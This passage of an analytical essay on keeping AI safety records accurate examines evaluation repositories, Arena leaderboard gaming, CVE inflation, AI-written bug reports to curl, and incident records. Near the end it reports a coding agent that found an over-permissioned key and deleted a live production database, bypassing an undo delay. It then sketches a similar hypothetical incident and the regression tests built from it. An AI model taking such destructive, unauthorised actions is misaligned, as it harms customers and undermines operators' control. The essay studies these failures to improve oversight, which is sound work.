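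People currently find these origins hard to trace. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 28% of producers and 31% of consumers had traced a model further back than its immediate parent. Respondents named obstacles including information spread across several sites and base models that their creators had not documented.

The same survey found little enthusiasm for bills of materials. When asked which measures would meet the most resistance, 60% of producers and 35% of consumers named compulsory use of the SPDX 3.0 AI Profile, a standard format for such bills. No producer picked a tool for generating them as a promising improvement. One producer compared tracking every data source to trying to "count every grain of sand on a beach". Consumers worried that automatic tools would produce incomplete or invented entries.

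A tool could probably record the base model's name, each library's version and the files a developer used, because these pass through software while the developer builds the model. It could not list the base model's training data if the company that made the base model had never disclosed it. Everyone who built on that model would then have the same gap in their records, and only that company could fill it.

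## Do shared evaluation repositories stay correct because people run them?

Evaluation repositories share tests as software, so anyone who doubts a test score on a model card can try to run the test again. Running a test is more likely to reveal a fault than reading a card, because broken code usually produces an error message. If practical use keeps any AI record accurate, it should keep these repositories accurate.

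### Questions, code and scores

Shared evaluation repositories contain questions with an answer key, the code that gives the questions to a model, and the resulting scores. These three parts can fail in different ways.

If an answer key gives B for a chemistry question whose correct answer is C, the software still runs normally and marks every model that answers C as wrong. Thousands of people could run the test without noticing the error, because finding it takes someone who knows the chemistry and works through the question. Users of Inspect Evals have complained about faulty questions as well as faulty code, according to the maintainers' 2025 funding appeal on Manifund. The appeal's example is SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs.

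Code can stop working even if nobody changes it, because it depends on other people's software. Many tests load their questions through Hugging Face's "datasets" library, and version 4.0.0 stopped some tests in Inspect Evals from running. EleutherAI (2025), the research group behind another large collection, the LM Evaluation Harness, ran into the same incompatibility and temporarily restricted its software to older versions of the library. By November 2026 Generality Labs required version 4.8.5 or later for Inspect Evals, so it had presumably adapted the tests.

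People notice a break like this quickly because it interrupts their work. But the Inspect Evals maintainers described a worse case, in which an outside change makes a test behave differently and nobody notices.

People can't compare two published scores unless they know how each tester ran the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 with one testing program and 48.8 with another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The paper treats both scores as valid.

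They also calculated perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from one set of Llama-2-7B predictions. It was 5.5 per token (tokens are the pieces of words that models process) and 8.8 per word. A reader who saw only the two numbers might think they came from different models.

### Repairs to the LM Evaluation Harness

The LM Evaluation Harness sends each question to a model, looks for the final answer in the reply and compares it with the key. In 2024 a user called thnkinbtfly changed how the harness looked for answers in three tests, and also changed the prompts. EleutherAI's *Releases* page records that the score of Orca2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 0% to 42% on a version of BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems.

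Orca2 had not changed. The harness had apparently failed to recognise its answers because of how they were phrased. The prompts also changed, so clearer instructions may explain some of the 42 points.

A score of 0% is easy to question, as was Zanzibar's figure of 125% for antenatal care. Many BBH problems are multiple-choice, so even guessing should earn some points. If the harness had missed only a tenth of the correct answers, Orca2 would have scored about 38%, and users would have had little reason to inspect the code.

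A less obvious fault affected GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that EleutherAI added in 2024. The May 2026 release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list a repair to code that deleted bracketed text from the answers. If two options were "[0, 1]" and "[0, 2]", for example, a model could have received two blanks. Two users each contributed part of the repair. The notes don't give the fault's effect on scores or the date it began, but if it was there from the start, it lasted about two years.

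The same release repaired faults in IFEval and MMLU-Pro. All three tests are among the six with the most results in the collection that Batzner and colleagues describe, so heavy use did not prevent these faults or guarantee that someone would catch them before the release. An error in GPQA's answer key would be harder to find, because few users could answer the questions themselves.

First-time contributors wrote at least part of ten of the 12 repairs to individual tests listed in the release notes. This doesn't prove that they found the faults while doing their own jobs. One of them, Chessing234, contributed to six of the repairs for this one release, and may well have been searching the code for errors, which is closer to an audit than to using the tests for work.

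It is harder to tell how fast EleutherAI fixes the problems people report. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, counted 628 open issues in September 2025, but GitHub includes proposed code changes in that total. The project also had 9,961 stars, which work like bookmarks, and 2,670 copies made by users, and a popular project will have a longer list even if its maintainers work quickly. In August 2025, an automatic check found that reviewers had approved 22 of 30 recent changes, so some code had probably gone in without a second person checking it.

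### How Inspect Evals checks its tests

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Inspect Evals previously checked new tests. Software tested parts of the code automatically, and volunteers ran each other's tests. Reviewers read the logs to make sure a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. Contributors then compared a leading model's score with the result from the original version and had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because researchers often don't publish their exact settings.

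This procedure catches mistakes in copying a test but not mistakes in the original. If the original has a wrong answer key, a faithful copy has the same wrong key and should produce the same score. Similarly, the accountant who checks the Dutch Business Register against the documents businesses submitted won't catch mistakes in those documents.

Cost also limits the check. Contributors who couldn't afford to run a whole test used a random sample, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the questions. If ten out of 500 questions were faulty, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. If the sample included one or two of them, the score would change by no more than four percentage points, which might not trigger an investigation.

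Fixing a test can make its old scores out of date. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires a new version number whenever a change could make results non-comparable. MLE-Bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions, needed a new version number twice in one week in February 2026. The maintainers removed a competition that was no longer available, then raised the time limit to six minutes per task.

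Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses illustrative numbers to show how changing a time limit can affect a comparison between models. GPT-4o submits a valid entry in 90.9% of competitions under the old limit, and GPT-5 in 95.5% under the new one. Rerunning GPT-4o under the new limit raises its score to 92.0% and shrinks the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5, though the samples are so small that either gap could be due to chance. To keep scores comparable after an evaluation is repaired, someone has to either pay to retest the older models or keep using the old version with its faults.

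The checking procedure became too much work as the collection grew to more than 120 tests. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the project stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May 2026. Authors now keep a test in their own repository and submit a short file that points to it. Each test installs separately, so an update to one can't break another.

According to the Inspect Evals user guide, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code still checks whether a submitted test runs, is secure and matches its description, and authors can appeal if it blocks their test. Most other quality checks inform users without blocking a test, so the new system relies more on authors to maintain their own work. In 2025 the maintainers had complained that authors lacked incentives to do time-consuming quality checks.

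Anyone who changes an existing test in Inspect Evals must run it on a few questions. The project's *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to expect a review within a couple of days. In 2025, the maintainers aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. One contributor reported that five of six proposed changes were reviewed within three business days, but the maintainers collected that testimonial for their funding appeal, so it may be more favourable than average. Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_evals* listed 65 open issues in December 2025. That is about a tenth of the number for EleutherAI's harness three months earlier, but Inspect Evals is a much smaller project.

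### Two popular archives that closed

Papers with Code, which started in 2018, was a website where researchers could look up papers, their code and leaderboards that ranked models by score. Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, says it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, although that count may date from well before the site closed. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* dates the closure to 24 or 25 July 2025. CodeSOTA wants to attract the site's former users, but Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025.

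Meta owned the site and apparently gave no public reason for closing it. In 2026 Niels, a Hugging Face engineer, wrote on the forum Hacker News that he was reviving it. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and at the time he was verifying the results himself. The old data is still public, but the archive becomes less useful as new models come out that it doesn't include.

Readers of the Open LLM Leaderboard didn't have to run tests themselves, because Hugging Face tested the models that users submitted and published the scores. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page says it evaluated over 11,000 models from 2023 onwards, and the leaderboard has about 13,000 likes. Hugging Face switched to new tests in June 2024, as scores were levelling off.

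In January 2025 a user noticed a backlog and asked why DeepSeek V3 was missing (T145, in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*). A member of the leaderboard team replied that evaluations were slow because the computers were full. Users rarely notice missing entries, and this one did only because the model was already well known. The team needed more computers, which further reports from users would not have supplied.

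Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard and gives no reason on the leaderboard's page. Possible reasons include the cost of testing large models and developers tuning their models to the leaderboard.

| Repository | Main use | Signs of popularity | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | Running tests | 9,961 stars and 2,670 copies (September 2025) | New release in May 2026 |
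| Inspect Evals | Running tests | 307 stars (December 2025) | New release in November 2026 |
| Papers with Code | Looking up papers and scores | Over 18,000 papers (date unknown) | Closed in July 2025 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Looking up scores | About 13,000 likes and over 11,000 models tested | Archived |

None of these figures measures the number of users, and the stars and likes come from different websites. Still, the leaderboard closed despite having 13,000 likes, while Inspect Evals has continued with far fewer stars.

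The two collections that people run are still active and the two archives are not, which fits the idea that using a collection for work helps keep it active. But there are only four cases, and ownership could explain the difference just as well. If EleutherAI abandoned its harness, anyone with a copy could continue it. A leaderboard needs someone to keep paying for the website, the staff and, in Hugging Face's case, the computers.

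### Pooling scores in one format

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026 to collect test scores in a single format. By 4 May it held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. A record has fields for who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and how to interpret the score.

Two sources supplied 83% of the collection, which the coalition describes as crowdsourced. AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, supplied 71% and Hugging Face 12%. Every other source supplied less than 4%. The 27,444 results from Hugging Face appear to be scores from the archived Open LLM Leaderboard, because that total equals 4,574 models multiplied by the leaderboard's six tests.

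Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, giving equal weight to each of the 31 formats the results came from.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Where the questions came from | 96% |
| Which measure the score uses | 77% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature (how much the model's answers vary) | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |

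Readers need only the fields at the top to rank models, but they also need those at the bottom to repeat a test. The pattern fits the idea that people fill in what readers use, but many of the scores come from papers that never reported the settings. The coalition also deliberately accepts incomplete records to avoid losing valuable data, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Taking more results directly from testing software should help, because the coalition's tools can copy many of the settings automatically.

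Even the model names, which are always present, are inconsistent. The list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. They rank seventh and eighth, but would rank second if combined. Software checks every submission for required fields and valid formats, and both spellings pass.

The common format also makes it easier to find wrong scores. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared the answers with official results from HELM, a testing framework from Stanford. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the Pythia models were blank and scored zero, while the reruns produced answers that scored low but above zero. On another test, the two runs used different questions because a change in the underlying software had reordered the data.

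Rerunning a test can therefore reveal an error that people who only read the score would miss. But Batzner and colleagues estimated that repeating every test in the collection would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, and considered the lowest figure unrealistic. People share scores to avoid this expense, so most will not repeat the tests to check them.

The coalition never edits a record after accepting it, so that earlier research based on the record remains reproducible. To correct an error, someone adds a replacement or marks the old record as retracted. When Batzner and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had yet disputed a contribution. That could mean the scores were copied correctly, or that few people had checked a collection only a few months old.

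The EvalEval Coalition offers co-authorship of its papers for substantial contributions, and its *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to make a score appear on a model's own page. Grudin recommended direct benefits of this kind, but these reward people more for adding scores than for correcting them.

### Use, paid staff or automated tests?

In September 2025, Inspect Evals had a growing number of users and a shrinking staff. Its maintainers had asked the UK's AI Security Institute to fund three full-time-equivalent workers, up from 1.5, but budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced the number to 1.2. They calculated that meeting their response targets at least 80% of the time would take 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week, and they expected to have fewer than 45. They warned that without more money they might have to cut engineers' hours so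 far that most bug fixes would stop.

The UK institute ran these tests itself but still did not fund enough maintenance. As with the National Vulnerability Database, more use created more work without adding the staff to do it.

However, use did help the project raise money. Staff at the UK institute wrote testimonials for the appeal, and donors on Manifund gave the $50,000 the maintainers requested. One donor who did not specialise in this field cited the endorsements as a reason to give. Organisations that depend on a tool may also contribute work to it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluator METR calls the Inspect framework central to its evaluations and helps develop it.

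EleutherAI's harness is a partial exception, because first-time contributors wrote many of its repairs. Someone still had to choose which changes to accept and then publish a release, so even a project with many volunteers needs a maintainer with time to review their work.

Automated tests are good at catching crashes and changes that break existing code, but they are less useful when the programmer has misunderstood the task. For example, someone who believes that bracketed text in GPQA is clutter may write code to remove it and a test that confirms its removal, and that test would pass every time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that their automated tests were basic and that people had to repeat the manual checks after each update.

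Maintainers' time, usually paid, therefore seems to best explain which repositories stay current. When people run the evaluations, they help maintainers find faults and raise money, while automated tests let a small staff look after more code. Compliance explains little, since most of the support for these projects comes from researchers, donors and institutions that want the evaluations. The projects' issue logs could better test whether maintainers' time is the main factor. If Inspect Evals took longer to fix bugs when its staff shrank, even though as many people were running its evaluations, that would suggest that labour mattered more than use.

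## When does heavy use make a record worse?

In the correction-loop model, an extra reader either makes a record slightly more accurate or makes no difference. Real users can also do harm. Some stand to gain from what an entry says, and some send reports faster than maintainers can check them. Most ignore entries they don't need, and a few want to attack the systems the record describes.

### Scores that developers compete for

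In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it measures. People now call this Campbell's law. For example, a school test can show what pupils know if teachers teach normally, but it shows less once high scores become the aim of the teaching.

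Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a leaderboard that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A formula turns the votes into scores, with more credit for beating a strong opponent. Journalists and AI companies follow the ranking closely, so developers want to rank high.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these contests and studied 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

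Picking the best result raises the reported score even when all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If ten identical versions have a true score of 1,200, and luck moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten will average about 1,215.

Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer who can choose to publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

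The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues' simulation is not much help because the reported gains are inconsistent. In one place they give a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and in another about 100 points from testing ten. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in.

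Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model. But a model can get better at winning votes without improving much at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

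Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Developers can still test several versions of a model and keep the results private, which Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to forbid.

New votes are a good way to correct lucky scores, because the luck does not carry over, but they help less when a developer has tuned a model to please voters. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned this way, and the leaderboard's operators later said Meta should have made this clearer. A developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the Arena version and the release version are identical.

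### Vulnerability entries as credentials

A CVE number can also benefit the person who reports a flaw, because it looks good on a CV. A post on jericho.blog (2025) describes "CVE farming", in which people collect several numbers for a single flaw. In one case, 34 hobby programs by the same developer shared the same faulty code, and the flaw received 34 CVE numbers. One entry listing all 34 programs would have given users the same warning. Instead, security teams had 34 entries to read, and anyone counting flaws got a total 33 too high.

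Academics have a similar incentive, because a CVE number suggests that their research found a real problem. In *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) checked 1,803 CVEs that researchers had claimed in 304 security papers. The software's maintainers had fixed or confirmed 66% of the flaws. Nearly half of the other 34% were still unpublished, so outsiders could not judge them. Maintainers openly opposed 52 CVEs, or about 3% of the total.

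Organisations that issue numbers for other people's software had assigned 49 of those 52. Vendors and projects that issue numbers for their own products had assigned only three, probably because they check a flaw before giving it a number. But a vendor may also refuse a number to protect its reputation, so if vendors alone decided what to include, the list might have less padding but leave out more real flaws.

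The obvious remedy is to merge duplicates and check entries before publishing them, as the post on jericho.blog recommends. Removing the credit would be riskier, because fewer people might report flaws.

A bad entry can be hard to remove once it is public. In August 2023 someone anonymously obtained a CVE number for a bug in curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the developers had already judged it an ordinary bug and fixed it in 2019. The NVD nevertheless rated it 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and other websites copied the rating, according to *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (daniel.haxx.se, 2023). MITRE marked the entry "disputed" but refused to withdraw it, reasoning that the bug could make curl repeat requests much more often than intended. Nobody knows whether the filer wanted credit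 or made a mistake.

### More reports than people can check

The curl project used to pay people who found security flaws in its code. During 2025 it received more and more reports written with AI, many of which described flaws that did not exist. One report cited a function that was not in the code and a crash that had never happened.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several ways to stop them. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banning people did not work well either, since they could open a new account the next day. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

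The reports have since become much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* in October that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. The payments ended at about the same time as AI models improved, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The workload did not fall when the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in his April post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that around 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In an informal poll on social media, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, he wrote that curl had for a time been receiving about ten reports a day.

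Stenberg (2026), in slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, said that handling reports takes "hours to days per issue" and that better reports take longer. Even at four hours each, ten reports a day would occupy five people full time. A high volume of reports can therefore leave more errors waiting for repair, even when the reports are accurate.

Even an accurate report may not belong in a vulnerability database. In November, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email from an Anthropic programme it had asked to join, which scans open-source software. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what the maintainers found.

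| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified something that needed fixing in 41 of its 45 reports, but only five were security flaws, all of low severity. The change recommended in the one completely wrong report would have created the flaw that the report described. If curl had published every report as a CVE record without checking, 40 of the 45 entries would have misled readers.

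*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl can't ignore minor flaws, because if the project refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue one. Curl has therefore become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Since 26 October, it has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it.

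The flood of reports also had benefits. The five confirmed reports identified flaws that already existed, so they made the record more complete and curl safer. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that anyone can now use AI to find possible flaws, and that the hard part is deciding which are real. Valsorda, a former head of security for the Go programming language, suggests that maintainers run the AI models themselves so they can choose when to scan and how many results to examine, though outsiders would probably still send reports.

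### Entries that nobody reads until an emergency

When maintainers can't handle every flaw, they have to rank them, as NIST now does. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies of how to do this. Most methods start from a flaw's severity, and some add the chance of an attack. One widely used system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

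Ranking flaws by probability alone can put rare disasters at the bottom of the list. Suppose one flaw has a 50% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 million. The expected damage is $5,000 from the first and $100,000 from the second. A team that ranks by expected damage would start with the second, but only if that flaw's entry in the record describes the harm correctly.

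Popularity affects AI leaderboards too. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of Arena's contests, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. They also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and it says in its current policy that the scoring formula corrects for this. The correction can remove bias, but a model with a tenth of the votes still has a margin of error about three times as wide.

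Safety records can contain important entries that nobody reads regularly. For example, the record for an AI system that controls the cooling at a chemical plant might explain how to switch to manual control if the system stops obeying commands. Engineers might need these instructions once in ten years. If someone moves the manual switch, nothing in the engineers' daily work will show that the instructions are wrong, so they will find out during an emergency.

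Suppose such an entry goes wrong only once every 20 years on average, and someone uses it once every ten years. In the correction-loop model, with the same chances of noticing, reporting and repair as in the earlier example, it would be correct only about 7% of the time in the long run. A perfect yearly audit would raise that to 98%, so some audits are worth keeping even for a record that people use and correct every day.

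The curl scan is the closest real evidence. Users report problems when curl behaves unexpectedly, but Stenberg noticed that AI scans tend to find problems no user has run into. A systematic search can therefore find errors that ordinary use does not. However, the problems in curl were so minor that Stenberg was considering leaving the programme, so the scan does not show that audits find rare disasters.

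Auditors also have to look for these entries deliberately. If ten of 1,000 entries concern rare emergencies, a random sample of 50 will miss all ten about 60% of the time. The auditor would have to try the manual switch, not just check the paperwork.

An organisation could instead hold regular drills so that people use the instructions before an emergency. This works well when people know which emergencies to practise. But a drill happens only if someone schedules it, so it depends on the same kind of rule as an audit.

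### Attackers as readers

In October 2026 website owners learned of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The flaw let attackers run programs on someone else's server (remote code execution). Owners needed to know which versions to replace, and Stenberg updated PHP on his own blog that week. But attackers can use the same information to choose which websites to try.

Even a fix with no explanation reveals something about the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new code. Stenberg has noticed that whenever the curl project announces flaws and their fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes, and attackers can do the same.

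Valsorda had argued in June that secrecy matters much less than it used to because attackers can use their own AI models to find flaws. An attacker might have found the PHP flaw that way. But an announcement still shows attackers which program to search, including those who would never have looked there.

As a compromise, the curl project keeps high-severity and critical flaws private until there is a fix, and discusses the rest openly. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the less serious flaws. According to a post on daniel.haxx.se, details may appear in curl's public code repository several weeks before the formal announcement that other tools pick up. During those weeks, an attacker who reads the repository could know about a flaw that is not yet in a company's scanner.

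Maintainers can reduce the danger by first publishing the fix and a list of the affected versions, and waiting to publish instructions for demonstrating the flaw. This works less well for an AI model that people have already downloaded, because its developer can't update every copy. A public description of how to get around the model's safeguards could help attackers for as long as anyone runs the model.

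Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. If only three maintainers can read an entry, nobody else can tell them that it lists the wrong versions. Companies that fear lawsuits already have a reason to keep incidents private. The risk of helping attackers gives them another, and outsiders can't easily challenge it without seeing the details.

### Which harms can designers prevent?

Designers can prevent most of the harm from lucky scores and duplicate entries with simple rules, such as counting only votes cast after a model's release and giving each flaw one number. They can't stop developers from tuning models to win as long as the ranking matters. Designers can only partly prevent floods of reports. Limits on submissions and better AI tools could reduce the work, but Stenberg finds that AI still struggles to tell a bug from a vulnerability, so for now people have to decide.

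The other two problems are inherent, because people will not routinely read entries they don't need and a public record can't exclude attackers. Audits and drills can make up for the lack of readers, but they take extra work. Maintainers can limit what attackers learn only by choosing how much to publish and when, and each delay also keeps the information from people who need it to protect themselves.

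## How can AI safety records be designed to serve people's own work?

Whoever sets up an AI safety record decides what information goes into it, when people fill it in, how readers report mistakes and who pays for corrections. The evidence from health registers, vulnerability lists, model cards and test collections supports seven rules for these decisions. Little of it comes from controlled trials, so the rules are reasonable guesses that better evidence could overturn.

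### Deciding what to ask for

Every field should have a named reader who will act on the answer. Health managers in Zanzibar shortened clinic forms by dropping data breakdowns that nobody used. Designers of AI safety records could catch unused fields before launch by writing the reader's job title next to each field. If they can't think of one, they should delete the field unless someone might need it in an emergency.

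Model cards show what can happen when records aren't designed to serve people's own work. Hugging Face's card template puts the words "More Information Needed" in blank fields. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in almost 1.6 million documentation files and found that "information" and "needed" were the most common, which suggests that many developers never replace the placeholder. In two small samples, models whose cards more closely matched the vocabulary of a draft standard template had somewhat more downloads (a correlation of about 0.3), but among 39 very popular models there was no link. Word counts are a crude measure, but these results offer little evidence that users choose models for the fields a standards committee wants.

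People also fill in a record when they can't continue their work without it, as with CVE numbers and model pointers. But they tend to enter only what the next step requires, as MITRE did when it gave the Ray flaw an identifier but no affected versions. A required step should therefore ask only for the fields the next person needs, and people should have to give a reason for leaving any blank.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes a method for specifying how AI agents should behave. In this method, software that looks up evidence for an agent has to report one of four results: a value, a successful search that found nothing, a failed search, or an out-of-date value. People who fill in incident records could choose from a similar list. An empty field could mean either "we checked and lost no customer data" or "nobody has checked for lost data", and the two call for different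 responses.

### Keeping entries correct

Readers should be able to report an error in seconds. In the correction-loop model, more frequent reporting helps as much as more readers. The location of the report button also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. Likewise, an engineer who spots a wrong version number in a security scanner is more likely to press a button there than to look for the agency behind the data.

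People who report an error should be able to see whether a maintainer has read and accepted the report. The AI Incident Database lets readers view an entry's history, but a list of changes doesn't show why an editor rejected a correction. People who get no answer have little reason to report another mistake.

Easy reporting can also overwhelm maintainers with reports, as it did at curl. A quick form is enough for correcting a wrong date or version number, but someone who reports a new flaw should have to supply evidence, such as the logs Generality Labs asks for when someone reports a faulty test.

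Software can take over the checks that need no judgement, such as whether a link works, a version exists or two answers contradict each other. Song's method gives each rule for an agent a permanent number, and software confirms that at least one scenario and one automatic test cover the rule. Such checks can't establish that an entry is true, and the ones in Every Eval Ever missed a duplicate model name.

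Each field that can change should also show when someone last verified it and against what. For example, the OECD entry on the PocketOS deletion describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but no recovery. The AI Incident Database adds that Railway, which hosted the data, helped recover it. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back. Railway has an interest in saying so, but someone who read only the OECD entry wouldn't know about the claim.

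A label such as "Recovery: complete, according to the host; an editor checked this on 1 May" would tell readers how far to trust the field. The Ray entry showed that a date of last change is not enough for this. The OECD entry also lists PocketOS's industry as real estate, although the company makes software for car-rental businesses. The entry describes the product as a "rental management platform", which may be why the software that assigns industry labels chose the wrong one.

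### Paying for corrections and audits

Maintainers need stable funding, because reports are useless if nobody has time to act on them. The National Vulnerability Database and Inspect Evals both ran short of labour even though they had plenty of users. A multi-year contract would help, as would a compulsory contribution from the organisations that rely on the record, as Dutch law requires for the residents' register.

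The budget should also grow with the number of records to check. If each record takes 15 minutes, 100,000 records a year require 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff. Doubling the number of records would double the staff needed unless software made each check faster.

Part of that budget should pay for audits of the fields that nobody needs from day to day, because routine use rarely corrects errors in them. Auditors could use view counts to find neglected entries and check them against the facts.

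### From a deleted database to a release test

Suppose an engineer at a bicycle rental company in Ireland asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a test copy of the company's booking system. The agent finds an access key and uses it to delete the live database, which cuts the company off from 4,000 customers' bookings. The hosting company restores the bookings 30 hours later.

The PocketOS deletion happened much the same way. According to Abdelwahab, the agent found a key on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. People who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a different route that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

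At the bicycle company, software starts the incident record by copying the agent's commands, the time and the version numbers from the logs. The engineer adds that the cause was a key with too many permissions and that, as a repair, a person must now approve any deletion of live data.

The engineer then turns the record into a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool for this that records each point where an agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. An engineer can replay some of these steps from the recording and run others with new code. In this example, the replay supplies the recorded request to delete the database, and the new approval check runs in a sandbox with no customer data. The test passes if the check blocks the deletion.

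Chawla and Koul tried this on six sample failures, including the deletion of a production file. All six tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. They wrote the failures, repairs and tests together and simulated the AI model, so the results show that the method works as designed, but not how many real incidents it would catch.

They also made 192 small changes to the repaired code to see which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded action happen again. Most of the others made no difference to the recorded case. A test like this protects against a repeat of the same command but could miss another way of causing the same harm. For example, the bicycle company's test would not cover the mishandling of junctions, a kind of link between folders, described in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled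 Windows junctions*.

The replay also can't show whether a newer model would still try to delete the database. To find out, the company has to give the current agent the same repair job in a sandbox many times. Song's standard for safety rules is that the agent must pass every run. But an agent that would delete the database in 5% of runs would still pass all 20 out of 20 runs 36% of the time. The company would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

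Both tests must pass before the next release. This keeps the technical part of the record current, because an engineer has to update a broken test before the company can ship. Chronicle, for example, stops with an error if the agent runs a replayed step more or fewer times than it did in the recording. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests that look up current values each time they run. A test that expected exactly 4,000 bookings would fail as soon as another customer rented a bicycle, but one that first looked up the number would still work.

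Ordinary software tests can miss a decline in an AI agent's performance. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined Qwen Code, a coding agent with more than 300 automated tests. None of the tests measured how well the agent completed realistic tasks or set a limit on how much computing it used, and several releases passed them even though the agent had become worse.

The bicycle company also has a legal duty to record what happened. The European Data Protection Board's *Personal data breaches* counts accidental destruction of personal data, or loss of access to it, as a data breach. Companies must keep a register of every breach and report some of them to the data protection authority within 72 hours (EDPB, 2025).

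Whether the company must notify the authority of this outage depends on the risk to customers, so the lawyer needs to know how long it lasted and what it caused. A summary by the law firm Wyrick describes two of the EDPB's examples, both about ransomware. A company that restored its data within a few hours did not have to notify the authority, but one that took five days to restore its data from paper, delaying some customers' orders, did. The bicycle company's 30-hour outage falls between the two.

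The engineer and the lawyer can fill in one record and each take the fields they need.

| Field | Entry | Engineer's use | Lawyer's use | Would it decay without an audit? |
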